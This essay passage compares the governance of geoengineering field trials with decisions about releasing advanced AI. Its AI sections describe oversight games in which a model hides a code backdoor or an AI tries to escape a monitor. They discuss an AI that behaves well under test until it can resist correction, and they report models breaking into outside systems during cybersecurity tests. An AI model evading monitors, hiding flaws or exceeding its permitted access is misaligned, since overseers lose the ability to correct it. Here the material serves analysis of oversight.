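| Haida Gwaii, 2012 | About 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust | A company and the village that funded it | Went ahead without a permit |
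| Alameda, 2024 | Sea-salt spray | City council, after spraying began | Stopped |
| SCoPEx, 2014–24 | A few kilograms of calcium carbonate (planned) | Harvard, its researchers and a Swedish state company | Cancelled |

The strictness of the procedure had little to do with how much material a trial would release. The largest release went ahead because nobody asked permission. The two trials that never took place would have released water and chalk, but the researchers had announced their plans, which gave opponents a chance to stop them.

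### SCoPEx and its advisory committee

The SCoPEx team, led by David Keith and Frank Keutsch, wanted a balloon to release a fine mist of particles in the stratosphere and then fly back through it to measure the effects. The measurements would have improved computer models. The project's website, quoted in C2G's *An important opportunity to engage with SAI research governance*, called the experiment "not a test of solar geoengineering per se". Harvard's vice provosts, Shaw and Stock, later wrote in *An Update on SCoPEx* that it was meant to provide knowledge relevant to possible future use. Both descriptions were true, and opponents objected to the experiment because of its connection to future use.

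In 2019 Harvard set up an advisory committee of people from outside the university. With no existing model for such a body, the members designed a four-part review of the project's finances, scientific merit, legal position and engagement with the public. According to UC Santa Cruz, where co-chair Sikina Jinnah is a professor, the committee's job was to advise Harvard's vice provost for research on whether the experiment should proceed and under what conditions, but it could not stop the experiment itself.

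The main conflict was over a flight planned for 2021 that would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing anything. The team planned to fly near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people. That February, the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Council objected to the technology itself, which it believed could have catastrophic consequences, and said that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society.

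At the end of March the committee recommended suspending any flights in Sweden until people there had taken part in a proper public discussion. The researchers agreed, and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. The Saami Council's *Petition* describes this as a joint decision with Harvard. The team considered moving the experiment to the United States, but by August 2023 it had suspended work, and Harvard announced the end of the experiment on 18 March 2024. UC Santa Cruz attributes the cancellation to "a variety of reasons", which suggests that the Saami Council's opposition was not the only cause.

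In *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, Talati (2024), the committee's former co-chair, considers parts of its work a success but writes that Harvard created it "a bit too late" and with an American experiment in mind. Louise Bedsworth, who also chaired the committee for a time, writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that before it existed, the researchers had made choices that would have benefited from outside review. She adds that committee members and researchers then struggled over which of them should talk to the public. She recommends that such research teams include social scientists from the beginning.

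Bedsworth also reports that critics accused Harvard of creating the committee only to justify the project. The suspicion was natural because the university hosting the experiment had also appointed its reviewers, set their task and received their advice. The members did act independently in the one case that tested them, when they told the researchers to suspend a flight planned for that summer. They had more effect than the committee on lunar contamination, which protested about Apollo's splashdown and then gave way. But Harvard's researchers followed the advice voluntarily, and the committee acted only after the Saami Council had complained. Outsiders therefore found the plan's most important fault, which was that the team had arranged a flight in Sweden without talking to the people who lived there.

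*Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), by ten members of a committee attached to one balloon experiment, argues for standardised or centralised oversight that begins before an experiment does. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary, they concluded that reviewing each experiment separately had proved inadequate. Their committee had ended up handling a dispute about whether anyone should develop the technology.

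### Two readings of the cancellation

Some supporters of research think that deferring to calls for public engagement prevented harmless science. Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling*, written just after the 2021 decision, argues that activists who opposed all such research won by demanding public engagement, which sounds reasonable but can continue indefinitely. In the essay's account, delay harms people who have no voice in the debate. Sweden is the fifth least vulnerable country to climate change on one index, while the most vulnerable countries are mainly in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and nobody consulted people there about the delay. The essay also argues that there was no good reason to give local opinion special weight, since the balloon posed no particular risk to Swedes.

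The Saami Council's vice president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, gave this reading some support. She acknowledged that the first test had limited risks but still turned down a meeting, because a dialogue "would be seen as a negotiation", as if the Saami would accept the tests after some adjustments. No change to the flight plan could have met an objection to the whole technology, so the engagement that the committee asked for was unlikely to settle the matter.

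But the argument about local opinion also counts against Harvard. If the stakes are global, a university in Massachusetts has no more right than a village in Sweden to decide that the research should proceed. On the second reading, the dispute showed that the research lacked a public mandate. The safety of one balloon could not settle the matter until somebody had judged whether developing the technology was acceptable, and no public body had done so. Talati finds that no existing international institution can or will govern such research. The 2023 study *Dimming the midnight sun?* adds that Indigenous peoples are among those most vulnerable both to climate change and to any side effects of geoengineering, so the Saami also had a stake in the larger question.

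The two readings are compatible. The flight was harmless, and its opponents had a reasonable complaint that the organisers had no authority to answer. Cancelling SCoPEx probably did little direct harm to research, because releasing a few kilograms of chalk would have improved one part of the models but could not have shown how full-scale use would affect the monsoon. The indirect harm may be larger. Bedsworth quotes one of the lead investigators as saying, "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". If other researchers draw the same lesson, they will avoid a procedure that was meant to protect the public.

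In a possible alternative from Australia, the oceanographer Daniel Harrison is working with the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority on a cloud-brightening experiment over a section of the reef (O'Callaghan, 2026, *'It's extremely controversial'*). The authority is a public body already legally responsible for the reef, and the people who would benefit live near the people who would bear any harm. Harrison's modelling suggests that, without cuts in emissions, the benefit would last only a couple of decades. Stratospheric injection has no equivalent authority because its effects would cross every border.

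### The unilateralist's curse

The lack of a common authority matters most when any one actor can go ahead alone. Suppose that five countries are each able to carry out an act that would in fact do more harm than good. Each studies it honestly, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is

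1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if none of the five is reckless or selfish. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the more actors there are, the more optimistic that actor is likely to be. The chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 65% with ten actors and 88% with 20.

Requiring a majority of the five to approve would do much better, because at least three would have to make the same mistake. The chance of that would be under 1% if their errors were independent. But governments read the same papers and use similar climate models, so their errors are correlated. If they always erred together, the chance of a mistake would be 10% whether they voted or acted alone.

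When several bodies can each veto a project, useful research may be blocked by mistake. If a project would do more good than harm, and each of five bodies has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41%. SCoPEx had to satisfy several such bodies, including the university, its committee and the launch company. Deciding by majority vote reduces this risk, as well as the risk that a lone actor causes too much geoengineering.

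Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to go ahead while equally well-informed people hold back should take the others' reluctance as evidence of having made a mistake. This is good advice for irreversible acts, but following it would have silenced some people who were alone and right. It also won't restrain actors who stand to profit and don't care what the others think.

### Make Sunsets and Stardust

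Haida Gwaii is the closest real example of the unilateralist's curse, because governments had already agreed to limit ocean fertilisation to research and one company disagreed and acted alone. Make Sunsets, a small American company, has also acted alone. It launches weather balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. At a kilogram of gas per balloon, it would need 15 billion launches to match the sulphur dioxide from the Pinatubo eruption, so it cannot meaningfully alter the climate. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman 2026) reported on 2 December that the company had 13 months of cash left.

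The company's political effect has been larger. In January 2023, after it launched balloons from Mexico without permission, the Mexican government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments.

Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust Solutions in 2023, and the company has raised $75 million, including $60 million in a round announced in October 2025 (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It is developing its own particles and equipment to disperse and monitor them, and it wants governments as customers. It has hired lobbyists in Washington as it seeks regulation and possible American contracts. Stardust describes its present work as research and development, not deployment, and says the world may one day need an emergency brake.

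If Stardust sold only to governments, the company would not make the final decision, but its technology would become available to governments that could not develop it themselves. That would worsen the unilateralist's curse by increasing the number of actors able to use it. Stardust's investors also need someone to buy the product eventually, which gives the company a strong reason to find that cooling is safe and necessary.

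Stardust's record on openness is mixed. SRM360's *Stardust* reports that a 2023 presentation to investors mentioned low-altitude outdoor experiments that the company had not told the public about. Stardust has since described them as equipment checks with commercially available materials, such as the white smoke used in air shows. In December 2025, Talati complained that the company had published no peer-reviewed research and had no outside oversight. In May 2026, Stardust disclosed that its particles consist of silica and calcium carbonate and released technical papers (linked in Geoengineering News, 2026, *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle*). Critics now have a specific proposal to examine.

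The newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* reported that Stardust planned airborne experiments for April 2026 and hoped for full use by the end of the decade. Modified jets would fly at about 18 kilometres, draw in stratospheric air and test the particles inside the aircraft, without releasing any. SRM360 cites later reports that Stardust has no current plans for outdoor tests. In December 2026, Kushnir and three co-authors, including Stardust's co-founder Amyad Spector, argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help to build the measuring tools that any decision would need. Better measurement would help regulators and critics, but they would have more reason to trust measurements from someone other than the particles' inventors.

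### The treaties and bans

Few binding rules apply to outdoor geoengineering trials. In 2010 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until it had an adequate scientific basis and the risks had been properly considered. They made an exception for small-scale studies in a "controlled setting", but did not make clear whether that could include the open air. An expert quoted in Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking critics say* (2024) thinks the wording could allow small field experiments, and notes that the decision is not legally binding. The United States, home of SCoPEx and Make Sunsets, has never joined the convention.

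A year after the release off Haida Gwaii, members of the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted a stronger measure, an amendment that would ban ocean fertilisation unless a government had assessed the project and issued a permit for legitimate scientific research. Members could later extend the amendment to other marine techniques, but it does not cover particles released in the stratosphere. It takes effect only after two-thirds of the members have formally accepted it, and by 2025 only about half a dozen of more than 50 had.

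Governments have agreed on little since then. According to Lazard, two resolutions on reflecting sunlight have been proposed at the UN Environment Assembly, and neither passed. Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for a non-use agreement that would end public funding for the research. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that existing international law already weighs against solar geoengineering. Two days before it was published, the UN climate conference in Antalya closed without agreeing on its main decision, a poor sign for any new treaty on solar geoengineering.

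Some American states have acted faster. In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to affect the weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Much of the public pressure for such laws comes from people who believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft trails are chemicals sprayed to control the weather, but the bans also apply to real experiments. The bans are clear, but they make no exception for trials shown to be safe, and companies can avoid them by moving to another state.

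In *Field Experiments*, Smith (2025) thinks that trials large enough to advance the technology will need government sponsors, and that other countries would find them hard to prevent. Smith hopes the sponsors will create a planning forum that other countries could join. The forum might provide some international oversight, but the countries that wanted to proceed would have designed it.

### Britain's programme and the Reykjavik summit

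Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has set aside £56.8 million to find out whether cooling the climate could ever be feasible, safe and governable. It awarded about £45 million of this to 21 projects in 2025, and five of them include outdoor experiments. ARIA lists one on thickening Arctic sea ice, two on spraying seawater into clouds, one on giving clouds an electric charge and one on mineral dust in the stratosphere.

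The dust experiment avoids the release that SCoPEx had planned. According to SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, a balloon will carry a box of tiny samples to an altitude of between 15 and 22 kilometres, where the box will open to expose them for up to a few weeks. The samples will stay inside the box and return for analysis. This removes almost any conceivable physical risk, but it would not satisfy people who share the Saami Council's objection to the technology.

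ARIA avoided Harvard's delay by setting up its oversight committee in late 2024, before it had chosen the projects. ARIA's *Oversight and governance* gives the committee the right to scrutinise outdoor experiments, advise against funding them and comment publicly on the agency's decisions. If ARIA ignores the committee's advice, it may therefore have to defend that choice in public. However, ARIA appoints the committee and makes the final decision, and it has no authority over research that others fund. Talati, who served on the SCoPEx committee, is also a member and brought some of the lessons from that experience.

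The first experiment to go through the process was the Arctic one, a £9.9 million project over three winters in which researchers pump seawater onto existing ice, where it freezes and thickens the sheet. On 9 December 2025 ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval if ARIA confirmed that the team had obeyed all laws, including those on Indigenous rights, and the team kept engaging with local communities. ARIA's chief executive replied nine days later. In answer to an information request, ARIA reported that a Canadian law firm had concluded that the project had all its permits and had engaged with local Inuit. The trial was due to start in January, so a refusal would have come very late, but the committee's advice and the chief executive's reply are both public.

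By early 2026, only one of ARIA's five outdoor experiments had begun. It involved putting water on ice at two sites in Canada. In February, according to ARIA (2026), somebody wrote to complain about aerosol spraying overhead, although the ice experiment was the only one the agency was running outdoors. In April, the agency had still not confirmed a site in Britain.

ARIA also pays for research on who should decide about full-scale use. Its report *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other parties in a crisis over stratospheric injection. None of the groups agreed on a framework for governing it. The players argued mostly about sovereignty and strategic advantage, and often overlooked those representing science. Those playing governments used the unclear line between research and deployment to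 protect their own experiments. Countries that could not check evidence themselves could not take part as equals. Role-play by 35 people is weak evidence of what real governments would do, but real negotiators have so far not agreed on a framework either.

In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit, a closed-door meeting about intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is growing more confident but remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. According to *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* (Martin, Elliott and van Osdol, 2026), the organiser, a programme of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, hoped participants would agree on priorities for the coming years.

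The organisers offered to pay travel costs for Indigenous, young and Global South leaders, whose involvement they considered "critical for legitimacy". But *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, an account by DSG, the nonprofit that Talati founded, reports that people from the Global South and from communities vulnerable to climate change were a small share of those present. It also says that some participants pushed for the field to move faster with fewer constraints. The meeting had no power to approve or forbid a trial, but the funders and researchers who attended will help decide which trials governments are asked to approve.

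## Decisions about advanced AI

No country has tried to cool the planet at full scale, so the argument over geoengineering is still mostly about small trials. AI companies, by contrast, release more capable systems every few months, and each time somebody has to decide that the new system is safe enough to release. The most serious fear is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Most of those who fear it are thinking of superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly everything. If they are right, whether to train or release some future system could be a one-time decision.

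### The comparison with the atomic bomb

In 2022, Ord drew lessons for AI from the atomic bomb, but expected the parallel to be loose because AI is not a weapon, the world was not on the brink of total war, and the builders might be companies instead of competing national programmes. Ord still worried about racing, because if the first team to succeed takes most of the reward, every team is tempted to skimp on safety. Ignorance about rivals can make this worse. In 1943, American physicists who did not know how far Germany's work had progressed began theoretical work on radioactive poisons, fearing that the Germans might already have some.

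Ord also noticed that people use the word "conservative" in two opposite senses. In 1939, Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while the physicist Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would happen and take precautions. In later discussions of AI safety, developers assumed slow progress and safety experts assumed fast progress, and both called their assumptions conservative. A company can therefore honestly describe its safety case as conservative even when it has assumed that the danger won't arise.

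Max Tegmark, who had earlier worked with Bostrom on the odds of a doomsday catastrophe, called for AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before releasing one, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, named the probability of losing control the "Compton constant", after the story that Arthur Compton set a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The paper calls the story apocryphal, and accounts of the limit differ. Buck reported three in a million, the paper gives three in 100,000, and The Guardian gives one in three million.

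### What the 90% measures

Engels and colleagues studied scalable oversight, the use of weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent:

- *Mafia:* five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
- *Debate:* a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- *Backdoor Code:* one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it.
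- *Wargames:* an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model narrates and decides who won.

They gave each model an Elo rating, the scoring system used in chess, for each role. The difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how ratings in each role rose with a model's general ability, as scored on a public leaderboard. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points above the overseer in general ability. Their estimates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

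These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent ten times in eleven, and ratings in the game rise one point for each point of general ability. The overseer then wins half the time against an AI 400 points more capable. With one model in between, each of the two checks works 76% of the time, and both work 58% of the time. With three models in between, each check works 85% of the time, but all four work only 52% of the time because there are more checks that can fail.

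The paper does not give 90% as an estimate of the Compton constant. Tegmark may have been thinking of the closest results, failure rates of 90.0% in Backdoor Code and 90.6% in Wargames. Engels and colleagues write that tests in more realistic settings could provide an estimate, so their own results mainly demonstrate a method.

The method relies on strong assumptions. The models behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to humans. The calculation treats the checks in a chain as independent. In Debate, a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The games also assume that the AI is trying to defeat its overseer. Estimating the real risk would require the probability that an AI would try and the probability that every other safeguard would fail, and there is no agreed way to calculate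 either.

Companies may not be using the safeguard modeled in the games. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### The risks that AI researchers accept

Some people who build AI estimate risks far above Compton's supposed limit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, more than 30,000 times Buck's three in a million, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Hubinger judged current models low-risk, however. Other experts' estimates vary widely. Engels and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as estimating a 10 to 20% risk of loss of control, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as estimating a negligible one.

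Hubinger, who works in the AI industry, estimates a 10% chance of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that means 800 million expected deaths. Kent thought no government would have approved the RHIC collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and 120 was only an upper limit on the collider's expected deaths.

This estimate is still a personal judgement, like the informal guess that Compton may have remembered, and it covers every company's work over ten years. Someone who accepts it could still work at an AI company, reasoning that rivals would carry on if the company stopped. That reasoning has some force, but every company can use it, so together they may take a risk that none of them would choose to take alone.

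Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. The driver at least asks, whereas most people who would bear the risk from AI have had no chance to refuse it.

### Who can refuse a new model

Several bodies now review advanced AI in the United States, where the leading companies are based.

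| Procedure | Who reviews | Evidence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Company staff and some outside testers | Tests on the unreleased model | Company executives |
| Federal voluntary review | National Security Agency and others | Classified tests of hacking ability | None under the order |
| Federal export controls | Commerce Department | Not public | Can cut off access |
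| California and New York laws | State officials and the public | Published frameworks and incident reports | No approval before release |
| Illinois law | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Annual audits | No approval before release |

In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards each would require. Outsiders sometimes do substantial testing under these frameworks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 before release. These testers gathered their own evidence, which CERN's policy committee does not appear to have done, but the company decided how to act on their findings.

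On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up a federal review in which developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under the order, this section may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The benchmark also measures hacking ability, not whether people can control a model, so a model could pass easily and still be uncontrollable.

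Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and a more capable model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. It said the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had described a narrow way around Fable's safeguards that exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

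The Commerce Department probably acted under a 2018 export law that lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commerce secretary said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish what had changed.

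On 26 June, while those controls were still in force, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, then waited about two weeks for permission to release it widely. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law behind it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

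Unlike Apollo's committee and the LHC's critics, the Commerce Department could stop a project against the builders' wishes. But outsiders can't tell whether it found a real error. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said that the government had hired none of the experts it needed and called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The government was also already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, which gave people reason to suspect its motives. Conner and Anthropic both want Congress to pass a law letting the government block a dangerous model under published rules, and Conner would add review by the courts.

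State laws are more open but weaker. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

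Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The value of the audits will depend largely on who picks and pays the auditors, and on whether they run tests themselves or only check that a company followed its own framework. Elected legislatures in three states passed these laws, which gives the laws a better claim to legitimacy than a secret directive, though only for those states' residents.

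### What the resignations reveal

Staff can judge a company's internal review better than outsiders can, and in autumn 2026 some staff at AI companies condemned theirs. The Center for AI Safety reported that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

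Robinson's departure is the more informative of the two because Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders rely on. The resignations suggest that some people close to the work thought they could achieve more by leaving than by objecting internally, which is a bad sign for any internal review, but neither shows that a particular release was unsafe. Two resignations are also a small sample, and employees who are satisfied with the reviews rarely say so publicly.

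In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged employees who prioritize safety to quit. Mass departures might put pressure on the companies, but they would also remove the employees most likely to find a flaw before release. The engineers who warned about the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* could do so only because they still worked on them.

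### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present these limits as compatible with building smarter AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, but that companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares their goals, if it were far beyond their understanding.

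A limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and perplexity shows how uncertain it remains:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company and said perplexity was a good candidate for one measure among several.

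Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that perplexity does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay under a cap on perplexity and still make its models more capable in the second stage. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent measure for research but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

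There is some evidence on how much a limit would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov is unsure this would hold, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into other methods. That delay could be valuable, but only if researchers used it to learn how to control the next models.

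The proposal would at least address one of Kent's complaints about the colliders, that nobody had agreed on a standard before the reviews began. But it would set a limit on capability without specifying an acceptable risk. In Pachocki's version, each company would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. The companies might then end up certifying that they had met their own condition, as NASA's managers did before Apollo 11 returned. In June, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had suggested an international body that could slow AI development. Such a body could check the companies' claims and restrain the most optimistic company, which would otherwise set the pace for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

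### Whether AI is a one-time decision

The physicists of 1946 could compare the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. Nobody has an equivalent central calculation for AI that a reviewer could check. *Comprehension Audits* describes a proposed way to argue that controls are sufficient for deploying an AI that might work against its developers, but reports that nobody has yet demonstrated such a safety case for a real system. The lack of a calculation is not in itself evidence of danger, because the argument that AI might escape control is just as hard to express in numbers.

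AI also develops in many steps, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this makes it misleading to compare it to a single gamble. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A business or hospital would normally want an AI to prove reliable in small tasks before trusting it with important ones, so mistakes would show up before they could do much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience over drastic restrictions based on speculative risks. By resilience they mean many ordinary defences that limit harm and help society recover.

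The events of June support part of this argument. Anthropic withdrew a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people soon after receiving an order, and restored it within three weeks. No one could withdraw a gene drive that way. But withdrawal works only while a model runs on its developer's computers, because nobody can recall every copy once a company has published the model for anyone to download.

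The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the correction they rely on would no longer be possible if people lost control. Engels and colleagues write that "we may only get one chance" to control the first superhuman systems. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well in every small task until it had enough power to resist correction. Its good record would then be weak evidence of how it would behave with that power, just as Bana's sterile mosquitoes were weak evidence of how a gene drive would behave.

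Dividing a gamble into many steps doesn't by itself make it safer. If each step has a probability p of permanent loss of control, and the steps are independent, the chance of still being in control after n steps is

(1 − p)^n

If each step carries a 1% risk, that chance falls to one half after 69 steps, or about 34 years at two major steps a year. If the risk is 10%, it takes fewer than seven steps, or a little over three years. People may learn from each step and reduce the next risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the risk could also rise as the systems become more capable.

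The two sides disagree most about whether AI will always have to pass through society's slow process of building trust. AI used to develop the next AI does not, because a company can use a system for its own research before any customer or regulator accepts it. Companies are doing this now, and OpenAI expects it to determine the pace of progress within a few years, according to The Decoder. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but *Comprehension Audits* reports no research on how people could oversee large volumes of AI-written code and experiments.

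Even tests inside a company can have effects outside it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic was able to investigate and publish what went wrong, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It could do so because the models were not trying to hide what they had done and people could still switch them off.

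Most steps in AI development are probably reversible, but nobody has shown that all of them will be, and an irreversible step may not look different beforehand. Outside review is most justified before steps that would make mistakes harder to correct, such as publishing a very capable model for download or letting AI run research with little supervision. The federal review takes place shortly before a model's release, when the company may already have been using the model for months, so it can come after some of these steps.
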